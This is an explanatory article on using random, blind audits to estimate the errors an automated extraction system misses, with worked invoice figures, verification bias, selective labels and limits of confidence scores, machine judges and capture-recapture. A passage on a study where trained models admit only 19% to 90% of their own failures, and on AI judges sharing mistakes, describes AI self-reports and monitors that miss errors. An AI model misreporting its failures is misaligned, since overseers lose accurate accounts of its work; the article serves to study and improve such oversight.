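# Blind audits as a measure of the errors an automated system cannot report about itself

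## What a blind audit is and which errors it counts

A blind audit estimates how often an automated system makes mistakes that it does not detect. People draw a random sample of the items the system has handled, work out the right answer for each without seeing the system's, and then compare the two. U.S. courts have ordered versions of this audit to check how lawyers and their software sort documents for lawsuits, and British Columbia's cancer registry uses one to check language models that read pathology reports.

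Blind audits fill a gap in ordinary record-keeping. Suppose a company's system reads 120,000 supplier invoices a year and copies the supplier, amount and due date into the accounts. The system flags 6,000 of them, meaning that it marks them as items that may be wrong and should go to a person. Staff check those 6,000 and correct 600, so the dashboard shows an error rate of 0.5% (600 out of 120,000). Nobody checks the other 114,000, called passed items, which the system completed without a flag.

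| | System wrong | System right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 5,400 | 6,000 |
| Passed | ? | whatever remains | 114,000 |

The cell for invoices that are both passed and wrong is empty. An invoice that belongs there contains an undetected error, so the company has recorded it as correct. The 0.5% therefore includes only errors that staff have already fixed, not those still in the accounts.

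Engineers who build flagging programs have their own names for this cell. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls an error that escapes the flag an "audit risk" and a needless flag an "audit cost". Confusingly, its "auditing system" is the flagging program itself, with no human check involved. In its experiments, the new models typically had a lower audit cost than the old ones but a higher audit risk. A company that installed such a model would see fewer needless flags and a lighter workload, but its dashboard would not show the extra errors getting through. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) uses the corresponding rate, "selective risk", which is the error rate among accepted fields. It aims to accept as many fields as possible while keeping that rate under a ceiling.

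Researchers can compute these quantities because their test documents come with an answer key, but the company has none for its 114,000 passed invoices. It also can't safely assume that the empty cell is close to zero. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that extraction errors often come from failures the model cannot observe, such as unreadable originals and ambiguous layouts.

### Running the audit

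The company has to define what counts as wrong before anyone reads an invoice. The document-extraction work on selective risk scores each field separately, with different rules for exact text, numbers and meaning. The company instead counts an invoice as wrong if any field is wrong. Either definition is defensible, but a company that chooses one after seeing the results will be tempted to decide doubtful cases in the system's favour.

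Then it fixes the sampling frame, the list of items from which it will draw the sample. Here that is all 120,000 invoices the system processed in the year. The audit cannot find errors outside the frame, such as an invoice that the mail filter threw away before the system saw it. The frames of real audits also leave items out. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), written for an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers, covers only the documents left after keywords and other filters have been applied, and it assumes that somebody has already established that this collection is complete. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes an audit in British Columbia whose frame held only pathology reports that an older rule-based program had classified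 as reportable tumours, so a tumour that the older program missed could not appear in the sample.

The company draws 1,500 passed invoices and 300 flagged ones from the frame, giving every invoice within each group the same chance of selection. It shuffles the 1,800 together and removes the flags, the system's output and any corrections by staff.

The sample includes flagged invoices, even though the unknown cell is in the other row, mostly because an auditor who receives only passed invoices knows what the system concluded about every one of them. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, lists this among the reasons why checks of a discard pile can mislead: reviewers know that someone or something has already judged all of it irrelevant. To deal with this problem, the Virginia court's order combines 300 documents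 from the pile marked relevant and up to 2,500 from the pile marked irrelevant into one sample. The expert who reads them isn't told which pile a document came from or how anyone coded it before.

Mixing has limits, because an auditor who knew the company's proportions could guess "passed" every time and be right for five invoices in six. But the auditor still couldn't tell which invoices were the exceptions, so each one would be worth reading properly.

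The auditors now read the original invoices and enter the fields themselves. Their answer is the reference judgment, and the company will score the system's answer against it. At the British Columbia registry, the experts had one minute per report and used a screen that hid whether either program had already assessed it.

A reference judgment can itself be wrong. *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron, 2026) describes a study by the law firm Redgrave in which one expert read 1,000 documents blind and marked 73 as relevant. The researchers then showed him an AI tool's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant, and he changed his mind on ten. Cameron points out that, without a second expert to rule on the first one's decisions, nobody can tell whether the tool had caught real misses or its reasoning was just persuasive.

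In the last step, the company unseals the system's answers and compares them with the auditors'. Some of the disagreements will be the auditors' mistakes, which should not count against the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), a law-journal article partly by staff of the document-review company Relativity, recommends reviewing the conflicts a second time with the original classification in view and logging every judgment that changes. The log matters because this second pass is no longer blind. It lets the company report the error rate both before and after the auditors saw the system's answers, so readers can see how much the second pass changed it.

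### Filling in the table

After the unsealing, 45 of the 1,500 passed invoices turn out to be wrong, or 3%. Applying that rate to all 114,000 passed invoices gives an estimate of about 3,420 wrong invoices a year, with an interval that depends on the sample size. Adding the 600 that staff corrected brings the total to roughly 4,020, or 3.35% of the year's invoices, whereas the dashboard showed 0.5%.

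The company has to treat the two groups separately in this calculation, because it sampled flagged invoices far more heavily than passed ones. Suppose the auditors find 30 errors among the 300 flagged invoices, the same 10% that staff found. Pooling the two groups would give 75 errors in 1,800 invoices, or 4.2%, which overstates the rate for the year because flagged invoices make up a sixth of the sample but only a twentieth of all invoices.

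Two more measures come from legal document search, and they apply here if flagging is treated as a search for wrong invoices. Recall is the share of the items a search should find that it does find. The company's system flagged 600 of about 4,020 wrong invoices, so its recall is about 15%. The elusion rate is the share of the items a search or filter set aside that it should have found. Here it is 3%, the share of passed invoices that are wrong.

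People regularly confuse the two, usually by reading a low elusion rate as high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. A review discards 900,000, and 5% of those turn out to be relevant, so it has missed 45,000 relevant documents and found 55,000. Elusion is 5% because it is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while recall is 55% because it is the share of relevant documents that the review found. Real elusion rates can be much lower. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 case published by FindLaw, one side sampled 2,397 documents from its discard pile and found two that it then handed over, a rate below 0.1%. Calculating recall would also require the size of the pile and the number of relevant documents that the search found.

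The 300 flagged invoices are also useful for checking the top row of the table, which is less reliable than it looks. The 600 is a count of changes that staff made. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) distinguishes machine errors that a reviewer corrects, machine errors that the reviewer accepts, and correct output that the reviewer needlessly changes. Some of the company's 600 changes may have been to correct output, and some of the 5,400 invoices that staff approved may still be wrong. The company can estimate how many there are of each by comparing the blind judgments with what staff left in the accounts.

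A hypothetical in the ACEDS article shows how much this can matter. People have read a million documents and marked 250,000 of them relevant, and software has set aside another four million unread. A sample of the unread pile alone gives an estimated recall of 76%. Sampling the piles that people read as well turns up so many wrong calls that the estimate drops to 37%. The example is rather extreme, but the same problem can occur in a real review, because a sample from one pile can't reveal mistakes in another.

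### Why random, blind and repeated

An audit can have any one of these properties without the others, and each prevents a different fault.

Random selection keeps the sample representative, so its error rate can be multiplied by 114,000 to estimate the total number of errors. The estimate would be too high if a supervisor picked invoices that looked suspicious, and too low if the supervisor picked invoices from regular suppliers.

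Blindness prevents anchoring, in which an answer the reviewer has already seen influences their own judgment. An auditor who sees "€1,480.00" beside a smudged scan is likely to read the smudge as 1,480. Medical researchers call this review bias, and under the guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* they should state whether the people who set the reference standard knew the AI's output.

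Neither property ensures that the estimate stays accurate over time. The 3% describes one version of the system on one year's invoices. Ahmadia and colleagues advise validating again when the instructions to the model change, when its maker updates it, or when the documents themselves change substantially. The British Columbia registry instead divided its sample into twelve equal parts, and experts audit one part a month. If the company did the same, it would read 125 passed invoices a month and expect about four errors, which is far too few for a precise monthly rate. But fifteen errors in a month would be hard to attribute to chance, and the company would know about them long before the end of the year.

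### Checks that resemble an audit

When people review flagged items, the system chooses what they read, and they usually see its answer as they read. This is the check most likely to be mistaken for an audit, because people do read the system's work. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* covers a form-reading workflow in which a customer can set a confidence threshold. AWS explains elsewhere that when a result falls below the threshold, "the form and prediction go for human review". A separate setting sends people a random percentage of all forms "regardless of inference confidence scores", and AWS recommends it for auditing a model. (Amazon closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026.) So the service's designers treated review and auditing as different jobs. Unlike the threshold, the random setting reaches items the system passed, but the check is not blind if reviewers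 also see the prediction.

The same division appears in insurance. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype that filters out extractions with confidence below 0.7 and flags quality issues for reviewers. It also recommends periodic audits against expert samples.

Spot checks of outputs come closer, because they include passed items. A reviewer opens a few items, looks at the extracted values next to the scan and asks whether they seem right. That question is easier than "what does this invoice say?", but reviewers are more likely to get it wrong. It can be hard to tell from a description of a check which question the reviewers faced. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports on *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a case in which an AI tool made the final calls on relevance and LinkedIn disclosed that people were reviewing "samples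 taken from each responsiveness type". The court found this disclosure sufficient and did not make LinkedIn hand over its elusion estimates. Samples of each type would cover both rows of the table, but the quoted phrase doesn't establish whether the reviewers could see the AI's call.

A pre-launch test can be random and blind and still not measure how the system performs on live reports, because it uses documents that somebody assembled beforehand. The registry's first model scored 98% on reportable tumours in its test and 85% in the audit of live reports. Gondara and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their original dataset, in which they had deliberately included many rare kinds of non-reportable tumour. As a result, both the training and the test reports differed from the ones that arrived every day.

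## Why a system's own records cannot give its undetected error rate

Suppose the company had never run the audit and had only its records for the year, which show 120,000 invoices, 6,000 flags and 600 corrections. Assume, for simplicity, that staff handled every flagged invoice correctly. The company still couldn't work out how many passed invoices were wrong, because very different numbers of undetected errors would have produced the same records.

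| Wrong passed invoices | Total error rate | Share of all errors flagged (recall) | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 6,000 flags, 600 corrections |
| 3,420 | 3.35% | 15% | 6,000 flags, 600 corrections |
| 11,400 | 10% | 5% | 6,000 flags, 600 corrections |
| 114,000 | 95.5% | 0.5% | 6,000 flags, 600 corrections |

Economists call this an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. More data of the same kind does not resolve an identification problem. If the company processed ten times as many invoices, with ten times as many flags and corrections, it would also have ten times as many passed invoices that nobody had read, and every percentage in the table would stay the same.

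### The range the records allow

Manski's approach to missing data starts by assuming nothing about the missing part and working out which answers remain possible. The company's total error rate is a weighted average of the rates in its two groups. Flagged invoices are 5% of the total and 10% of them are wrong. Passed invoices are the other 95%, and an unknown share of them, *e*, is wrong:

total error rate = (10% × 5%) + (*e* × 95%) = 0.5% + 0.95*e*

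Since *e* can be anything from 0 to 100%, the total can be anything from 0.5% to 95.5%. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) gives these worst-case bounds for the probability of any event when some outcomes are missing. The range is always as wide as the missing share, here 95 percentage points.

Nobody at the company would believe the top of that range, and a manager can't do much with a range that wide. Manski recounts that Cochran, who in 1954 helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys with missing answers, later decided its results were too large to be useful. But the width accurately reflects how little information the records contain about unchecked work. To narrow the range, someone has to read some of the passed invoices or assume something about them.

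### Narrowing the range by assumption

The company could make the fairly modest assumption that the flag does no worse than picking invoices at random, so passed invoices are wrong no more often than flagged ones. That caps *e* at 10% and lowers the upper bound on the total error rate from 95.5% to 10%. The company would then know that between 600 and 12,000 of its invoices were wrong.

Epidemiologists faced a similar calculation early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had results only for people who had taken a test. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) combined those results with weak assumptions of the same kind about infection among untested people. For New York on April 6, 2020, it put the infection rate between 0.8% and 64.5%. There too, a believable and informative upper bound was much harder to get than a lower bound.

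Stronger assumptions give a single number. If passed invoices were wrong exactly as often as flagged ones, the total error rate would be 10%. If none were wrong, it would be 0.5%, which is the figure on the dashboard. The audit estimated 3.35%, so the first assumption would have put the rate far too high and the second far too low.

The records can't show which assumption is right, or even whether the modest one holds. Manski calls assumptions about the distribution of missing outcomes "non-refutable" because nothing in the data could contradict them. Suppose the system flags blurred scans, most of which it has read correctly, but passes crisp invoices with a new layout on which it has mistaken the subtotal for the total. If enough suppliers adopted that layout, passed invoices would be wrong more often than flagged ones, and the company would still see 6,000 flags and 600 corrections. Confidence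 scores and machine judges (second models that grade the first one's output) would add records, but using them to narrow the range also requires an assumption about how they relate to the right answers.

Some undetected errors are discovered later, such as when an underpaid supplier complains. If suppliers reported that 200 of the passed invoices were wrong, the lower bound would rise to 800 errors, or about 0.67%. The upper bound wouldn't change, because an invoice without a complaint could still be wrong. An overpaid supplier may well keep quiet.

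Catalogues of AI failures have this limitation too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 incidents with verifiable public sources and found that no monitoring alert had fired in 19 of them. People discovered those failures through audits, manual review or user complaints. This is decent evidence that alerts miss serious failures, but it can't give the share of all failures that go unnoticed, because someone had to notice each failure before it could enter the catalogue. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a case study of one system of AI agents, acknowledges that its collection includes only failures that had stopped being silent.

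### Verification bias

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because doctors often give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive. The resulting distortion in estimates of the first test's accuracy is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published an influential account of it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they have little information about cancer in men below it.

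Cronin and Vickers work through a hypothetical screening programme in which 500 people have a scan:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, which suggests a sensitivity (the medical name for recall) of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes' correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans is about 67 cancers, and one eighth of the 400 with normal scans is 50. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

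The company is in a worse position than the screening programme, because without an audit it checks no passed invoices. It knows only about the errors that the system flagged, so the system appears to flag 600 errors out of 600. The audit estimated that it actually flags about 15% of errors.

Some figures are still reliable under this kind of checking. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if the test result alone decides who gets the definitive check, the test's predictive values remain unbiased. The company's figure of a 10% error rate among flagged invoices is therefore sound. The company can use it to decide whether flags are worth the staff time, but not to judge how many errors the flags miss.

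Begg and Greenes' correction assumes that only the test result influenced who was checked. It would fail if other symptoms had led doctors to order biopsies for patients with normal scans. Similarly, staff who open passed invoices because the amounts look odd will probably find a higher error rate than in passed invoices overall, so scaling up their findings would overstate the total.

The correction also depends heavily on how many missed cases the check happens to find. Cronin and Vickers discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test in 435 participants that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of the participants had received the definitive examination, which found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculated that finding a single missed case would have cut the figure to 70%.

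Researchers often overlook verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976–1980 in which 26% had the bias without their authors recognizing it. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Those figures are old, but the mistake is as easy to make with AI output. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), blind readers checked 650 LinkedIn records that the language model Qwen had labelled as remote or not. They found 14 records that the model had wrongly labelled remote and 73 remote records that it had missed. Someone who read only the records labelled remote would have found only the first 14 errors.

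### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers usually call this problem selective labels, a name Lakkaraju and colleagues gave it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample of all defendants. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease from ECGs, describes verification bias as a closely related problem.

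D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment data showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no such data when the software would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because the loan was never made. The best available answer was a range, with one end assuming that all those applicants would have defaulted and the other that all would have repaid. The invoice bounds come from the same reasoning.

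*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that estimating unknown outcomes from similar cases with known outcomes, such as released defendants with the same age and record, can mislead. Something missing from the data may have affected both the decision and the outcome. For example, a judge may have reacted to how the defendant behaved in court. Such estimates also require every case to have had some chance of receiving a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely reasonable, because some cases are so clear to the people deciding that their outcomes are never observed. If the company checks only flagged invoices, passed invoices have no chance of being checked, and reweighting the flagged ones cannot correct for that.

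This can also matter for legal compliance. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) note in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that an assessment based only on observed outcomes may misjudge whether a system meets that requirement.

The company has a big advantage over the courts and the lender because the right answers for its passed invoices are on the invoices, and somebody only has to read them. In the courts, nobody can look up whether a jailed defendant would have come back, because the defendant was never released. Lakkaraju and colleagues had to work around this by using differences between human decision-makers.

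### Why a random draw works

The company draws 1,500 of its 114,000 passed invoices at random, so each has the same chance of selection, about 1.3%. If an unknown number *W* of the passed invoices are wrong, the sample will contain *W* × 1,500/114,000 wrong invoices on average. Dividing by the sample size of 1,500 gives an average sample error rate of *W*/114,000, which is the true error rate among passed invoices.

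That calculation doesn't depend on what caused the errors. Even if they all came from one supplier, all dated from December, or were all on invoices that the system read with high confidence, the draw would still take the same share of them on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the company could have drawn equals the true rate. The estimate from any one sample can still be too high or too low by chance, but a larger sample reduces this imprecision.

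Most of the data is still missing, since 112,500 passed invoices remain unread, but now a lottery has decided which ones to leave out. The unread invoices are therefore not systematically better or worse than the ones the auditors read. Manski considers the assumption that data are missing at random rarely credible, and says the ideal randomized experiment is perhaps the only setting where scientists agree that the assumption is credible. The company's lottery justifies the assumption in the same way as the randomization in such an experiment.

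In April 2020, Indiana tested a random sample of residents for Covid-19, as Menachemi, Yiannoutsos and colleagues (2020) describe in *Population Point Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Based on a Statewide Random Sample*. According to the Fairbanks School of Public Health, 1.7% of participants had an active infection and another 1.1% had antibodies. This gave an estimate that 2.8% of the state's residents, or about 188,000 people, had been infected. Case counts alone would have been consistent with a wide range of totals.

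### What the draw needs, and what it leaves unknown

Indiana's survey also shows how the original problem can return. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) reports that the state contacted 15,495 people and obtained a sample of 3,658. If people who suspected they were infected were more willing to take part, the estimate would be too high.

Some invoices may be illegible. Suppose the auditors had found 45 errors but couldn't tell whether 30 of the 1,500 passed invoices were right. The sample error rate would then be somewhere between 3% (all 30 right) and 5% (all 30 wrong). Leaving out the 30 would mean assuming they were wrong as often as the rest, which is doubtful because they are the worst scans.

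The sampling frame has to be complete for a similar reason, since an invoice outside it has no chance of selection.

The audit also needs a usable reference judgment. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the auditors would disagree with the system, but this equals the error rate only if the auditors are right, and they may not be. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Random selection can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The argument for random selection also doesn't require the auditors to be blind. The case for blindness rests on anchoring, and only experiments can show how strong that effect is.

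Even a perfect audit doesn't show which of the unread invoices are wrong. The company can correct the 45 wrong invoices it found, but it should expect about 3,375 more among the 112,500 that nobody has read. To find them, it would have to read the rest, or work out what the 45 have in common and search for that.

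## Other ways to estimate undetected errors and what each assumes

Reading 1,500 invoices takes staff time, and researchers have proposed faster ways to fill in the empty cell of the company's table. Each replaces the worst-case range of 0.5% to 95.5% with a single figure by adding an assumption. Some of these assumptions are reasonable, but to check them the company usually needs labelled invoices, for which someone has established the right answer.

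### The system's own confidence

Many systems give each answer a confidence score. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that about 97% of the invoices scored at 97% are correct. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the company could average them instead of running the audit. An average of 97% over the 114,000 passed invoices would mean that about 3,420 were wrong.

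Calibration is a relation between scores and right answers, so it can't be checked from the scores alone. Training can also upset it. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) gives calibration figures (lower is better) for models before and after training to follow instructions. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Qwen3-8B went from 0.026 to 0.175 and LLaMA-3.1-8B from 0.012 to 0.286. Rescaling the scores using labelled answers brought these down to 0.049 and 0.037. The paper's own method, which uses no labels, did about as well on Qwen (0.048) but only brought LLaMA down to 0.142. A company without labels could not tell which of these two results it had got.

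How well an uncertainty measure works also depends on the kind of output. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared several measures that need no labels, using Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, and all of them performed close to chance on long answers.

A language model can also state in words that its answer is wrong. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how stable such admissions are. They used a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, so a program can check every answer. They first taught a small model to report its failures, then trained it further with rewards for correct solutions only, and repeated that second stage 20 times. Across the 20 runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. In six runs that differed only in how the computer grouped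 its calculations, which changes the rounding slightly, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

If the company's flag were as unstable as that, its 600 caught errors would be hard to interpret. They would imply about 670 errors in total if the model admitted 90% of them, but about 2,300 if it admitted 26%. A new version of the model could move the company from one figure to the other without any visible change in the work. Measuring the admission rate requires looking at failures the model did not admit, which are the errors the company is trying to count.

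These were mostly models far smaller than commercial ones, and nothing in the second stage rewarded them for reporting failure. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to use a neutral phrase whenever a particular marker appeared, and in 19 of 20 runs it still followed that rule perfectly at the end. Explicitly training a model to report failures honestly might therefore make its reports more reliable, but the company would still have to check that the training had worked.

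Confidence signals are better at ranking than at giving an error rate. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) found that the ratio of a model's consistent labels to its inconsistent ones correlated with accuracy at 0.86 for GPT-4o Mini. Choosing among four models by this ratio picked the most accurate one in 60% of cases, and the accuracy lost in the other cases was small. The company could use a signal like this to decide which passed invoices to read first, but the signal wouldn't give it an error rate such as 3%.

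### Accuracy estimates from unlabelled data

A second family of methods combines old labelled data with new unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simple version. Suppose the company has 2,000 labelled invoices from last year, and the system got 3% of them wrong. The company finds the confidence score that 3% of those invoices fall below, say 0.91. If 5% of this year's invoices score below 0.91, the method estimates this year's error rate at 5%. In the paper's experiments on images and text, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

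They also proved that no such method can work for every kind of change in the data. An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the system must also tell credit notes from invoices, and it calls a document a credit note whenever it finds a minus sign. In last year's labelled sample of 1,000 documents, it was wrong about 100:

| | Minus sign | No minus sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit notes | 90 | 10 (wrong) | 100 |
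| Invoices | 90 (wrong) | 810 | 900 |

This year half of all documents have a minus sign, up from 18%. One explanation is that suppliers are sending more credit notes, while each type of document looks the way it did before. Half the documents would then be credit notes. The system misjudges a tenth of each type, so the error rate would still be 10%.

But suppliers may have started printing minus signs for other reasons, and a minus sign may still indicate a credit note only half the time. The system would then misclassify half the documents with a minus sign and about 1.2% of the rest (10 of 820), or 25.6% overall. The unlabelled documents could look identical in both cases. Garg and colleagues call the first kind of change label shift and the second covariate shift, and they show that a method that is right about one will be wrong about the other.

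Most methods rely on an assumption. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common one is that the inputs may change but the relation between an input and its right answer does not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the right answers change and the inputs stay the same. None of its label-free indicators moved at all. The company would face this case if new contracts made payment due 30 days after delivery, regardless of the date the supplier had printed. The invoices and confidence scores would look the same as before, but many more due dates would be wrong.

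Within those limits, the estimates can be accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, combined several confidence-based estimators and tested them on image classification under 197 kinds of change, including skin-lesion photographs from seven other collections. Their estimates of accuracy were off by 3.09 percentage points on average, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method, but their estimates of sensitivity were off by about 16 points.

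An estimate that accurate would be very useful to a hospital checking whether a model's accuracy has collapsed on images from a new scanner. But the company's error rate among passed invoices is only 3%, so an average miss of three points would be as large as the rate itself. The misses would probably be smaller for a system that is nearly always right, but the company would need labelled invoices to confirm this. Li and colleagues state that accuracy cannot in general be identified without labels, and they recommend a small labelled sample when the data may have changed severely.

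### Machine judges and votes

The company could have a second model read all 114,000 passed invoices and count its disagreements with the first. That count equals the number of errors only if the second model makes no mistakes, or if it happens to miss as many errors as it raises false alarms.

Suppose the judge makes the same mistake as the system on half of the 3,420 wrong invoices, so it flags only 1,710 of them. If it also flags 0.5% of the correct invoices, the estimated error rate is 2.0%. If it flags 5% of the correct invoices, the estimate is 6.4%. The true rate is 3% in both cases, and the company can't tell from the judge's output whether the estimate is too low or too high.

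Two models could plausibly share half of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade other models' answers tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because it approved wrong answers that it would also have given.

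Newer models also tend to make errors on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

A standard formula turns such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, it is

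*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The three judges were therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families and got 2.2. At the correlation he measured (about 0.39), the number could never exceed 2.6, however many similar judges he added.

Kohli had nine judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. However, differences in difficulty between items explained little of the shortfall, and better ways of weighting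 the votes closed at most 11% of it.

A majority vote can be less accurate than one of the models voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

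Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested whether more readings would help, using programming mistakes that a computer could confirm. Dong collected 110 short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the tests the model had seen but failed a hidden set. Three machine judges then read each function without access to the hidden tests. Two judges read it eight times each, and the third read it four times. Across all twenty readings, the judges raised at least one blocking objection to 53 of the 110 defective functions and none to the other 57. They also objected to 54 of 150 functions that had passed every test.

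The figure of 57 overstates how much judges miss in ordinary work, because every function had already passed one set of tests, which removed the easy mistakes. Two models that rated the cases afterwards agreed that in 44 of the 57, the written task did not settle which answer the hidden tests required. A careful human reader might have passed those too. No person checked these ratings, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study. The twenty readings were also not fully independent, because one judge gave nearly the same verdict every time. Dong roughly estimates that they were worth nearer thirteen independent readings. Still, 32 of the 110 errors remained undetected after forty readings by six kinds of model, so it is weak evidence that an item is correct when many judges find no error in it.

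Machine judges remain useful for finding particular errors. If staff confirm 900 of a judge's objections to passed invoices, the company has 900 real errors to fix and a firmer lower bound on the total. To estimate an error rate from the objections, the company also needs a sample of human judgments to correct for the judge's mistakes.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Similarly, the number of errors that two checkers both find can help estimate how many they both missed.

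Suppose one checker finds 200 errors, another finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. The second checker found 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If the second checker also found 30% of all errors, its 150 would be 30% of the total:

200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Between them the checkers found 290 different errors, so 210 would remain.

This assumes that an error one checker found was no easier for the other to find than any other error, but usually it was easier. Suppose there are 500 errors, but a careful reader can see only 300 of them because the other 200 are on scans where the wrong amount looks plausible. The first checker finds two thirds of the visible errors, which is 200, and the second finds half, which is 150. By chance, 100 errors will be on both lists. The estimate drops to 200 × 150 / 100 = 300, which is only the number of visible errors. The company would believe that 50 errors remained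 undetected when there were 250.

Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2017), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, acknowledge this limit. They estimate how many errors an unlimited number of workers would eventually detect, and leave out any that such workers would never notice. Their main concern is false alarms, which make the estimate too high. If 20 of the first checker's original 200 finds and 10 of the second's 150 were not errors, the right calculation would be 180 × 140 / 60 = 420, not 500. False alarms badly distort more elaborate estimators of this kind, because these infer how many errors were missed from those that few workers reported, and few workers tend to report any given false alarm. Chung and colleagues therefore based an estimator on how often the majority verdict about a record changes as more workers vote.

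Dong's data allow a rough test of the simple formula. In a separate experiment, he had 140 data tables with known faults. A rule-based program flagged 92 of them and a machine judge flagged 65, with 45 in common. Capture-recapture would have estimated the total at 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, which is close to 140. Its estimate of the faulty tables that escaped both checks is less accurate, at about 21 when the true number was 28. These two checkers were also very different. Two language models that miss the same faults would overlap more, which would lower the estimate.

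Chung and colleagues also object to estimating total errors from a checked sample, as blind audits do. In a list of 858 restaurants, 106 of the 367,653 possible pairs were duplicates. A random 2% sample contains about two duplicates on average, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 50, and their four samples gave very different totals. This is a real obstacle when errors are as rare as one in 3,500, but much less of one at 3%. Chung and colleagues add that nobody can be sure the people checking the sample have found every error in it, which applies to any audit, including the company's.

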